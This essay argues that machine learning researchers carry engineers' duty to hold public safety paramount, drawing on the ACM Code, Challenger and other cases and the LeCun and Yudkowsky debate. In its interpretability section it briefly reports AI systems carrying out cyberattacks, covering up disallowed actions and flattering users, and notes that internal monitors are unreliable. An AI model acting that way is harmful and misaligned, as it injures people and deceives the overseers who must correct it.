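The guidance attached to the 2026 rules is more demanding than the rules. Members must take all reasonable steps to protect the public, which may mean doing more than law and industry best practice require. When they innovate, they should pay particular attention to unknowns and to the possibility that new technologies won't perform as expected. They should not increase anyone's health or safety risks for the sake of commercial competitiveness. They also may not delegate their accountability to artificial intelligence. The institution had in mind civil engineers who use AI, and it gave no instructions to the people who build it. Even so, the advice about unknowns and commercial pressure is more relevant to a company training the largest model yet than to most bridge projects.

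### Why engineers put the public first

Engineers impose risks on people who never hired them. A driver can't inspect the welds in a bridge before crossing it, and she can't sensibly refuse to use bridges, so she relies on the engineer to have checked them. Engineers are free to build only because millions of people are willing to rely on them. An engineer who sacrifices the driver's safety for a client's convenience abuses the trust that allows her to build.

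Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, points out that lawyers and physicians owe their primary obligation to the client or patient, while engineers owe theirs to the public. A patient can question the surgeon and refuse the operation, but nobody asks each family living below a dam for its consent. Paula McMahon, the trustee responsible for ethics at the Institution of Civil Engineers, writes that members must keep up high standards to retain trust (ICE, 2026).

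Cherri Pancake, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), made a similar case for computing in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. She argued that computing professionals understand the systems better than anyone else, and that only they are in a position to make sure the parts connect safely. On this view, people who can recognize a danger have to look out for everyone else.

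The argument is especially strong for catastrophic risk. If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, most of the dead would have had no say in building it, and many would never have used it. Very few could have judged whether a training run was safe, and none could have escaped by moving elsewhere. This does not make such a catastrophe likely, but if there is a real chance of one, the researchers who build such systems are taking that risk on behalf of people who cannot check their work or opt out.

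Luegenbiehl and Davis add a reason for engineers themselves to want the rule, using the example of Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, Lund's engineers unanimously recommended postponing it because they were worried about the O-rings that sealed the booster segments. The rings had eroded most on the coldest earlier flight and had hardly been tested below 40°F. The launch site would be close to freezing, so the engineers had to extrapolate. The Space Center was "appalled" at how thin the evidence was and pressed the company to reconsider. Lund's boss told him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund approved the launch, an O-ring failed, and all seven astronauts died.

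Without a common rule about safety, an engineer who objected to a dangerous job would be objecting as a private person, and her employer could treat her scruples as a defect and give the work to someone without them. If engineers in general put safety first, a replacement is likely to object too, so the employer has more reason to listen. Each engineer is therefore better off when all of them accept the rule. Lund might have pleaded that his job and his company's future were at stake, but a rule that allowed this excuse would protect nobody, because any engineer under pressure could use it.

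A machine learning researcher who hesitates over a training run will recognise Lund's position. She too has sketchy evidence, untested conditions and colleagues impatient to launch, and she has probably heard that if she doesn't do it, someone else will. A shared rule is meant to weaken that last argument, but it can do so only if people follow it. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if engineers generally ignored their code, Lund would have had no professional reason to obey it. The argument from imposed risk doesn't depend on whether other engineers comply, because people living below a dam are in just as much danger when the engineer's colleagues are careless.

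Luegenbiehl and Davis also deny that the duty depends on a promise. They think Lund would not be excused even if he never joined an engineering society. They compare the duty to an obligation that a court infers from fairness when someone has accepted a benefit, in this case the benefit of claiming to be an engineer. If they are right, a researcher who has joined nothing may still have taken on engineers' duties. Whether she has depends on how she presents herself to employers and the public. Privately feeling like an engineer creates no duty, because it does not lead anyone to trust her.

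They also ask who "the public" is. If the word means everyone more or less equally, a danger that affected only children would not count, which is absurd. If it means anyone at all, an engineer could never put a single person at risk, and so could hardly build anything. Davis takes a position between these and defines the public as people who lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. That could include astronauts whom nobody had told about the O-rings. The choice of definition hardly matters for human extinction, which is one of the few dangers that would threaten the public under all of them.

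### The public good in the ACM Code

Pancake was writing to announce a new code for computing. The previous code, ACM (1992), consisted of 24 "imperatives" addressed to ACM's own members. Its replacement, ACM (2018), took more than two years and three public drafts. According to the new preamble, "the public good is always the primary consideration". When several principles bear on a problem, professionals should reason through it with the public good as "the paramount consideration", and "paramount" is also the word engineers use.

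A marked-up comparison published by ACM shows that the drafters changed their description of the public good from "*a* primary consideration" in the second draft to "*the* primary consideration" in the third. They made the same change to Principle 3.1, where "a central concern" became "the central concern". The second draft had been inconsistent, because its preamble already called the public good the paramount consideration. The change still matters, because "a primary consideration" allows for others of equal rank, and a researcher might nominate the advance of knowledge.

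The third draft also opened by stating that computing professionals "must always support the public good". In a footnote, the drafters explained that they had put this first because it was the highest principle. They softened the wording in the final version, under which professionals should think about the broader effects of what they do while "consistently supporting the public good".

The Code's drafters had already defended their preference for "should" over "must" in *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM. They counted 76 uses of "should" in the third draft and three of "must". They explained that principles can conflict, and a professional who *must* follow two incompatible principles will inevitably violate the Code. With "should", she can set one principle aside and explain why. This reasoning is sensible, but "should" also makes it harder to show that anyone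 has broken the Code.

Some members complained that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything. The drafters replied that "the public" covers all affected people, who may disagree about what is good, but that a broad notion of good still makes sense to most of them. The vagueness does little harm when the outcome is mass death, which is clearly not in the public good, but it becomes a problem when the chance of disaster is small and the hoped-for benefit is large. A researcher who expects AI to cure cancer could argue that continuing serves the public good despite some risk of catastrophe. Engineers have less room for that argument because their codes hold *safety* paramount, though the word "welfare" in the same clause leaves them some.

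### Harm, and Becker's criticism

Principle 1.2 of the Code is "Avoid harm". Harm means negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". The examples include unjustified injury, unjustified destruction of information, and unjustified damage to property, reputation and the environment. The second draft also listed "unjustified death", which the drafters later replaced with physical or mental injury. They say the list is incomplete, and death clearly counts as harm, but the Code doesn't mention catastrophe.

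The same principle bears directly on catastrophic-risk claims because it obliges a computing professional to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If her superiors ignore the report, she may have to blow the whistle. The Code also warns that capricious or misguided reports can themselves be harmful, so she should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

Successive drafts of the 2018 ACM Code lowered the threshold for reporting. In the second draft, the duty applied "at work" and to "serious personal or social harm". The third dropped both limits. Earlier wording also required the researcher to "thoroughly assess all relevant aspects" before reporting, while the final version requires her only to "carefully assess relevant aspects of the situation". Carefully assessed signs that a system might be dangerous are therefore enough for her to report it, even if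 she can't show that it probably is.

The most controversial change concerned intentional harm. The third draft required those responsible for a system designed to do harm to ensure that the harm was ethically justified and to minimise any unintended harm. According to a footnote, the drafters added this "to make clear that the Code does not prohibit working in the defense industry". They explained that some respondents had found the principle inconsistent with military and police work, while others had pointed out that almost every system does some harm. Pancake mentions a government weapons designer who had asked whether the job inherently violated the Code.

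Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, thought the change had ruined the principle. Becker imagined a team choosing between a bomb that would only disable electronics and a hydrogen bomb. Principle 1.2 would have required the team to minimise only the harm it did not intend, so the team would have had no duty under the principle to choose the less deadly weapon. Becker raised this publicly in the summer of 2018, and the final text requires professionals to ensure that "all harm is minimized". Becker didn't know whether the criticism had prompted the correction.

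Becker had other objections, which the correction did not meet:

- The principle lacks a test of proportionality, under which the good that people aim at must outweigh the harm they do.
- Every example of harm contains the word "unjustified", so someone who believes a harm is justified can deny that it is harm at all.
- "Generally accepted best practices" are a low standard, as biased machine learning systems have shown.
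- The people who cause a harm are allowed to decide for themselves whether it is justified.

Becker goes too far in concluding that the principle is unethical by the Code's own standards. The drafters meant people to read the principles together, and someone who took the public good as paramount could hardly justify the hydrogen bomb. The final text also allows professionals to depart from best practice for "a compelling ethical reason", which permits them to do better but doesn't require it.

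The complaint about self-justification is much stronger. Becker contrasts the principle with academic research on human subjects, where a scientist needs an ethics board's approval to expose people to more than minimal risk. Principle 1.2 doesn't require anyone's approval. The drafters had been asked to define "harm" and "public good" precisely but refused, explaining in Communications of the ACM that social values change and that professionals should exercise their own judgement. Their reasoning works well enough for everyday decisions, but when the risk is catastrophic, the person judging it often badly wants to go ahead. A researcher with computing time booked for next month is a poor judge of whether her work justifies the danger to everyone else, and so is her employer.

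### What the Code asks of people who build learning systems

The drafters at first declined to write rules for artificial intelligence because they held that such duties followed from the general principles and that supporting materials would be easier to update than the Code. The second and third drafts of Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, therefore referred to "self-changing systems". The final version names machine learning explicitly, stating that professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems.

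If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, Principle 2.5 also requires people to reassess the risk frequently as the system "evolves in use", or not to deploy it.

Principle 2.5 of the 2018 ACM Code applies even without evidence of danger. A computing professional who concludes that "nobody knows yet" has an obligation under the principle, whereas a scientist can stop there.

The obligation is fairly light, though. A company may deploy a system it can't predict as long as it keeps reassessing the risk. That is reasonable for a program that recommends films, or even one that screens loan applications, because people can notice the damage and correct the program. Reassessment is no use against a disaster that arrives without warning and can't be reversed. Principle 1.2 has a similar limitation, since it requires people to undo or mitigate the harm they cause by accident, and nobody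 could undo an extinction. Only the second half of the rule, which bars deployment, offers any protection against dangers of this kind. The Code does not state this, so a reader has to infer it from the word "paramount".

The rule also concerns deployment, so it would not stop a researcher from starting a training run. Under Principle 2.9, on security, the best option may be not to implement a system, but only where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable". If a model might be dangerous before anyone deploys it, and nobody can predict whether it will be, the researcher has only the general instruction to take extraordinary care. She does, however, have to report any issue that might result in major risk. The third draft used "should" for this duty, and the final version uses "must".

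Under Principle 2.6, professionals should work only in areas where they are competent. A professional who discovers that she lacks necessary expertise must tell her employer, who can give her time to acquire it, find somebody who already has it, or drop the project. How this applies to frontier models depends on how one describes the job. Plenty of people are competent to train a large model, but it isn't clear that anyone is competent to build a system far more capable than its predecessors and keep it under control. If nobody is, the employer can't hire somebody with the missing expertise. Civil engineers could not rely on the narrower description, because being able to build a bridge that stands on its first day would not make them competent.

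The principle also makes the researcher's ethical judgement "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment", so she can cite the Code in her defence if she refuses to start a training run on ethical grounds.

Principle 2.7 revives the duty to educate the public, which was nearly all that electrical engineers owed it in 1912. Professionals should help people understand computing, including its impacts, limitations and vulnerabilities. The second draft required them to "counter any false views", but under the final version they should "respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information". This applies equally when a colleague tells journalists that extinction is certain and when an employer tells them that the idea is nonsense.

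Under Principle 1.3, professionals should also disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". So a researcher who publishes an accurate benchmark score but doesn't mention a danger she knows about falls short of the Code, even though she has made no false claim. If she doesn't know about the danger because she never looked for it, she falls short of Principle 2.5.

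The last of these duties concerns standards. NSPE's engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, which is a good rule for an established technology. But the shuttle's use of O-rings was so new that no manual of safety specifications existed for Lund to consult. Machine learning researchers are often in the same position. Under Principle 3.7, when a system becomes part of the infrastructure of society and appropriate standards of care don't exist, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed", which is stronger than the second draft's "may be a duty".

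This is one of the most ambitious sentences in the Code because it treats a lack of rules as a reason to write some. It applies only to systems that society already relies on, which would probably include a language model that hospitals and government offices use every day. It would not cover an experimental model in a laboratory, however dangerous.

### Whether the Code covers a researcher who ships no product

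A researcher might accept all this but reply that it is meant for people who make products. She writes papers and trains models to see what they do, and other people decide what to release.

The drafters clearly meant to include her. According to the preamble, the Code is for all computing professionals, including students, instructors and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". In their commentary on the second draft, the drafters listed "computer science teachers and scholars" among those they had in mind. They added that every principle outside the section on compliance applies to computing professionals whether or not they belong to ACM.

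Principle 3.1 makes clear that the Code covers research. It says professionals should explicitly consider the public good when they evaluate tasks associated with "research, requirements analysis, design", and later stages through to disposal. The word "research" was not in the third draft and was added for the final version. The principle is in a section for leaders, but the final wording of that section addresses any computing professional, "especially one acting as a leader". It also counts anyone with influence or educational responsibilities as a leader, which would include a professor with two doctoral students.

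One of the case studies published with the Code is also about research rather than a commercial product. Quinn, a fictional member of a medical research team, builds a program that links anonymous genetic results, clinical records and social media posts. An ethics board has approved the study. Quinn now wants to publish the source code so that other researchers can check it for bugs, which is good scientific practice. ACM concludes that releasing the program could allow others to identify the patients, and that the board may lack the technical knowledge to see this. It recommends that Quinn go back to the board and consider sharing the code only on request. Pancake gives a real example of the same problem, in which computer vision researchers found ways to build three-dimensional models of people from flat images but never intended them for surveillance or drones.

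The rules about deployment and infrastructure have little bearing on a researcher who deploys nothing, until someone else uses her work. She must still consider the public good when she chooses what to study, take extraordinary care over the risks of the models she trains, report signs of danger, and be open about what she finds.

The Code binds ACM members because they have agreed to it. For other researchers, it can at most describe duties they have for some other reason, such as the risks they impose on people who can't refuse them. Under ACM's procedures, people can bring complaints only against members of the association or its special interest groups. In October 2021, ACM's council widened the commitment slightly. Hanson explains in *Ethics and Values in the ACM Awards Program* that the bylaws now require ethical conduct of everyone who receives an ACM award, and that non-members must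 agree to abide by the Code before accepting one. This includes the Turing Award, so future winners will have to agree to the Code even if they have never made a product.

The ACM Code is also not a code for a licensed profession. American states license professional engineers, who sign and seal plans and can lose their licence for approving work outside their competence. Most engineers have no licence, as Luegenbiehl and Davis note, but those who do have a duty to the public that is backed by law. Machine learning researchers do not need a licence to start a training run, and they do not put a professional seal on their work.

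The lack of a licence makes the ACM Code weaker but also harder to escape. A researcher can avoid a duty that belongs to engineers by showing that she isn't an engineer, but the Code applies to computing professionals, and she is one whatever she calls herself.

ACM adopted the Code's sentence about extraordinary care in June 2018, the month OpenAI published its first GPT model, and has not revised the text since. Its ethics committee is responsible for recommending updates, but the 2021 amendment changed only who must follow the Code. The previous version lasted 26 years. The Institution of Civil Engineers has amended its code three times since 2018, most recently to deal with artificial intelligence.

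## Three challenges to the engineering image: neutral tools, no profession, too little understanding

A machine learning researcher has heavier duties under engineering codes of ethics than under the value-free ideal. But calling herself an engineer doesn't necessarily mean she accepts those duties, because many people who call themselves engineers have never read such a code. They mean that they build what other people ask for, and that someone else is responsible for what happens next.

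### "I'm just an engineer"

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) lists "I'm just an engineer" among the most common arguments data scientists give when challenged to take a political position on their work. They reason that engineers make tools, which people can use well or badly, so the users are responsible for the result. One computer scientist defended his facial recognition software this way. At a workshop on AI for social good, panellists described how AI had harmed communities of colour, and several computer scientists in the audience replied that nobody can know what research will lead to or stop others from misusing it.

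Researchers can apparently decline responsibility whether they call themselves engineers or scientists. When critics attacked a paper that used neural networks to classify crimes as gang-related, one of its senior authors replied, "It's basic research."

Green answers that engineers settle political questions through their designs, whether they mean to or not. When cars began to cause chaos in American streets in the 1920s, cities brought in traffic engineers as disinterested experts. Any signal timing would have favoured somebody, but the engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everyone and retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely. This helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong, although nobody had passed a law saying so.

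Green doesn't want engineers to take over such decisions, because unelected experts making them out of public view would endanger democracy. He thinks data scientists should be accountable for their research but not fully responsible for how others use it.

This seems about right for a tool with many uses. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, he would bear most of the blame for the deaths, though the model's builders would share it if they could have foreseen what he did. But some claims about catastrophic risk concern systems that escape human control, where there may be no malicious user to blame. In that case, the last people to make a decision would be those who trained and released the model, and they could not defend themselves by saying they only made the tool.

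### Passing responsibility along

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who build AI systems in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All of them thought ethics was important, and they knew about failures such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. But they assigned much of the responsibility to the legislators, employers and clients who decided what the system was for. One interviewee relied on the values of a "highly, highly ethical company" but couldn't remember what the acronyms in its motto stood for. Another called ethics "so nebulous that it's nice to think about" and said the first question was always whether a project was legal.

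Once a system was finished, the interviewees passed responsibility to its users and to the machine itself, which might keep learning in ways nobody intended. One compared the job to building guns for a living. Another imagined justifying a death caused by a medical system by saying that the team had done a safety analysis and missed the fault only because the system was so complicated.

The interviewees kept some responsibility for themselves, mainly because nobody else understood the technical choices. One said that clients never raised accountability because they didn't know enough about the algorithms to ask. Orr and Davis conclude that the clients have the power to decide but lack the builders' knowledge. This matters for catastrophic risk because employers can't act on a danger they don't recognise. Leaving the decision to an employer therefore does little good unless the researcher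 also tells the employer what she knows.

The way programmers organise their work makes it easier to pass responsibility along. Since the 1970s they have divided large programs into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects, and found that they divided responsibility in much the same way. A university researcher who had developed a general method for optimising models could think of no worrying uses for it beyond those common to all machine learning. An engineer who built translation demos left the problem of bias to whoever deployed the finished service. A technical lead closer to the final use, who built virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad to have program managers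 as a "buffer" between himself and the users.

One engineer thought even the comparison with guns overstated his role. He likened his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into a gun barrel.

To Widder and Nafus, these engineers seemed to be stating facts rather than making excuses, and to some extent they were, since an engineer often can't find out who uses her code. But a few interviewees had acted anyway. While inspecting a client's videos, one noticed that the garment workers in them worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and that the system her team had been asked for would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a program for detecting faces into one for recognising whose they were. Users could still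 do this, but with more trouble. Widder and Nafus recommend that engineers ask what their work makes easier or harder, instead of whether they have full control.

They also suggest three ways to reorganise the work. Companies could keep the modules but specify who handles each ethical question, and pass along documents that every later user adds to. They could write contracts that require suppliers to answer customers' questions, such as where the training data came from. Or they could give up modularity and build each system together with the people it will affect. The first would be the easiest and would probably change the least.

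Modularity is a weaker excuse at the companies that people worried about catastrophe are most concerned about. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers outside the biggest firms. The biggest firms build their systems and run them for the public themselves. If one company trains a model, tests it and sells access to it, nobody there can blame an unknown customer for what the model does during training.

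People inside such a company can still blame one another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions that prevent accountability, and one is that so many teams and managers share responsibility that nobody is answerable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the way several parts interact, and may not show until somebody uses the whole system. However the work was divided, each team could then report truthfully that its own part was fine. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, both the researcher who plans the training run and the manager who can cancel it have a good deal of responsibility.

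Bridge and building engineers divide their work too. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. The firm that made the steel had proposed a change to the rods that held them up. The structural engineers offered a version of the "I'm just an engineer" excuse, arguing that the connections were the steel firm's job, but the state of Missouri revoked the engineers' licences because they had approved the drawings.

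### The jet-engine comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is more optimistic about engineering. He doesn't think engineers can disclaim safety, but he expects them to achieve it in the ordinary course of making AI work. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that worrying about superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives his current position as executive chairman of AMI Labs.

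He has long held this view. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a half-joking post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes, which he compared to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off. In an interview for Time's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are.

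This argument has a lot of merit. A committee on turbojet safety in 1920 would have accomplished very little, because there were no turbojets to study. Later engineers made flying remarkably safe, mostly by fixing one fault after another. LeCun also has a design in mind. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction.

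However, engineers found many of those faults by investigating crashes. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Its makers had tested the cabin at well above the pressure it would meet in flight, yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing everyone on board. Investigators then submerged a fuselage in a tank, pumped water in and out to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the repeated changes in pressure weakened the metal until it cracked around the openings in the cabin. Their work made later airliners safer, and it was possible because the crashes left most of the world unharmed.

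In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argue that humanity would not survive the first failure of an AI powerful enough to overcome it. Someone who agrees with LeCun could reply that weaker systems will fail first and that engineers will learn from them. The main disagreement is over whether those lessons will still hold for stronger systems. If they do, refinement could work. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't, because a system that can defeat its makers is in a very different situation from one that can't, and nobody can test the stronger kind safely.

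The date in LeCun's comparison also matters, because nobody was flying a jet in 1920, whereas hundreds of millions of people now use language models. LeCun doesn't regard these models as the turbojets in his comparison. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he agrees that auto-regressive models, which produce text one piece at a time, are uncontrollable, but he thinks they aren't powerful enough to be a threat. On this view, safety depends on the models staying weak, and companies are spending enormous sums to make them stronger.

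Even if LeCun is right about how AI will become safe, he hasn't given researchers a reason to do less. By his own example, they must test a system before the public uses it, as engineers test an aeroplane before anyone boards. The comparison also holds only if researchers can test AI without endangering the public.

### A code without a profession

A researcher might accept that engineers have these duties but still say that she has no professional duties, because machine learning is not a profession.

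Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes the best case for this. By then, at least 84 organisations and partnerships had published principles for ethical AI, and many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no equivalent of a patient, and those in private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Doctors have also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. The ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison, with few specific rules of behaviour.

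Sanctions are also missing. A doctor can lose her licence, and patients can sue her for malpractice. Software developers in most countries need no licence, so a developer expelled from a professional body can keep working. Mittelstadt finds it unacceptable that the public must rely on developers' personal convictions or on companies' fear of bad publicity.

The ACM's procedures support his view. Under the version in force in 2022, a complaint normally had to reach ACM within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee could decline to pursue it, for example because another institution had a greater interest in the matter or because somebody had gone to court. If the chair recommended a penalty and the member objected, the case went to ACM's council, where three-quarters of all members had to find a violation more likely than not. The chair could also offer a hearing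 before three council members, two of whom had to agree. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in ACM's journals or expulsion.

A ban on publishing might hurt a professor but would hardly affect an engineer at a company that keeps its methods secret. The 180-day limit suits cases of plagiarism better than cases about dangerous models, whose faults may take longer to appear. ACM expected everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential, so the public might never hear of a case, even one that concerned its safety. The procedures forbade members to retaliate against anyone who reported a violation in good faith, but this did not bind companies, which are not members.

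Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine is less damaging to engineers than to the AI principles he was criticising, because engineers' codes put the public first even though engineers have no patients and most have no licence. The law has also changed since 2019, notably with the European Union's AI Act, though the Act places its duties mainly on companies. Mittelstadt wanted more attention to the ethics of organisations, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition.

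Besides, a duty can exist without anybody to enforce it. *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, observes that software licences have long allowed developers to reject liability for their products. It argues that developers still have ethical responsibilities, citing Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of an old drug from $13 to $750 a pill. This was legal, but most people thought it was wrong. Similarly, if no board can take away a researcher's licence, the public has less reason to trust her, but she still owes care to strangers she exposes to a serious risk.

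Mittelstadt's point about history is harder to answer. Without a long record of cases, nobody has determined how much care is enough. Unlike a doctor, who can look up the accepted treatment, a researcher with a new kind of model has no manual to consult, and neither did Lund with his O-rings. Medicine acquired many of its rules on research after abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, but a field that may be facing a catastrophe can't plan to wait for one before writing its rules. Mittelstadt adds that developers can't reliably predict the effects of their choices, which makes it hard to write any standard for good work.

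### Building without understanding

A structural engineer who approves a design can calculate the load it will bear. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at machine learning's best-known conference and told the audience that their field had nothing comparable and had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyes and glass, but said they had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He described an engineer whose model's error rate had jumped from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent because another team had changed how some software rounded numbers. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affected health care and public debate.

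LeCun replied on Facebook that this was insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions had nearly always come before the theory behind them, and gave the examples of the telescope, which came before optics, and the steam engine, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues also cite. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because an earlier generation had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly for lack of theory, despite evidence that they worked.

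LeCun was right that people have built useful things before understanding them, and events since 2017 support him on how far people could get without a theory. But Rahimi was asking for more simple experiments to explain why methods worked, not for everyone to stop building until the theory was finished. The precedents also differ in how much a failure harms other people. A poorly understood telescope gives a blurred image, but steam boilers that people understood poorly exploded and killed thousands in the nineteenth century.

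Yudkowsky and Soares argue more specifically that builders don't understand AI because they grow it instead of crafting it. Training starts with billions of meaningless numbers. The computer takes a piece of text, adjusts each number so that the model would predict the next word slightly better, and repeats this on an enormous scale. Engineers wrote this procedure and understand it well, but nobody chose the resulting numbers or can tell from reading them how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to having a person's whole DNA sequence without knowing what he will think. They infer that builders can't make sure an AI will want what they intended, and they call for a worldwide halt.

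The first part of this argument is sound, but the inference needs more support. People have grown crops and bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes, and they mostly got what they wanted by trial and error, in conditions they knew well. So the argument from growing leads back to the dispute over jet engines, and is strongest where a model is used in conditions that nobody has tried.

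Companies do get surprises of this kind. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in telling such stories, but this one is well known.

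Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some had hoped to explain it completely. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. There is also less time to wait for one, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't catch as much by reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. The team can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's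 interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on the individual neuron too soon. They had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that early model's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent were. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in a blog post, *Datasets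 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, the comparison with alchemy will soon be out of date. But an engineer needs to know what the whole system will do in a new situation, and she could understand each neuron without knowing that, just as someone who understood every shopper in a country might still fail to predict a recession.

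A researcher who can't predict what her own system will do still owes the public caution, just as a driver in thick fog should slow down because he can't see what is ahead. Douglas's standard of negligence covers only what a reasonable person would foresee, but a reasonable person can foresee being surprised. The post by testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that people routinely discover new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, even years after training.

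Engineers have other ways of being careful when they can't calculate. They build in a margin of safety, try things out on a small scale, keep people at a distance, watch for trouble and make sure they can stop. Most of these are open to the researcher with a training run next month. She can increase the model's size in smaller steps, cut it off from the internet, and decide beforehand which results would make her stop. Watching for trouble is harder, given what Lindsey says about the monitors. A margin of safety is harder still, because an engineer who isn't sure how strong her steel is can use twice as much, and nobody knows the equivalent for a neural network.

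She also can't vouch for what she built, which is what people most expect of an engineer. If she goes ahead, she is running an experiment with an unknown outcome on people who never agreed to take part.

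## What the field's own codes and job titles show

Machine learning societies, conferences and companies describe the people they want in their codes of ethics and job titles. These are evidence of whether the field endorses researchers' image of themselves as scientists or as engineers, though a committee can write a code that most researchers never read.

For a long time the field had few codes of ethics. In December 2016 a language researcher's blog post, *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?*, pointed out that three of the main organisations had none: the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the foundation behind the conference now called NeurIPS, and the society behind the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The writer thought this very unusual, since the ACM, the IEEE and even two societies for linguists had one.

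The post included a rough draft of a code, copied with small edits from existing ones. The draft listed responsibility to the public first, including the engineers' rule about safety, health and welfare, and responsibility in research second. In the comments, one reader said they had raised the matter with the NeurIPS board, which wanted to go ahead. Another said they had raised it with the ACL's board, "but no one seemed interested".

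### Two societies that took over the ACM Code

The ACL later went further than any of the others by adopting the whole 2018 ACM Code, telling its members to read "ACM member" as "ACL member". It reworded only the principle on violations, so that members should encourage everyone who works on language technology, including non-members, to follow the code. In doing so, it removed the principle's reference to a formal enforcement policy and did not name a policy of its own.

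According to ACL's *Code of Conduct* for its 2026 conference, everyone who registers also agrees to the code of ethics. A researcher who attended therefore agreed to treat the public good as paramount, even if she belongs to no professional body and may think she has agreed to nothing. ACM members make their promise in much the same way when they renew their membership, so any doubt about how seriously people take such a promise applies to them too.

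The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) edited the ACM's code of ethics to apply to "AI professionals". It kept the sentences that matter most for catastrophic risk, which concern putting the public good first, whistleblowing, and not deploying systems whose risks nobody can predict. AAAI also considers AI a profession, since it describes the code as expressing "the conscience of the AI profession".

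The AAAI softened the ACM's rules on privacy. The ACM allows professionals to use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while the AAAI asks them to follow the applicable laws. The AAAI's editors were evidently willing to relax a rule, so they probably meant to keep the ones on safety.

### The ICLR code beside the ACM's

The code of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences, is the most revealing of the group because it combines an engineer's code with several scientists' codes. ICLR acknowledges borrowing from the ACM and from British and European codes on research integrity, which deal with matters such as honest reporting and credit. ICLR kept the ACM's seven general principles in their original order, inserted an eighth on scientific excellence, and left out the ACM's sections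 on professional responsibilities and leadership.

| | ACM | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Person addressed | Computing professional | Researcher |
| Public good | The paramount consideration | Listed with knowledge and well-being, unranked |
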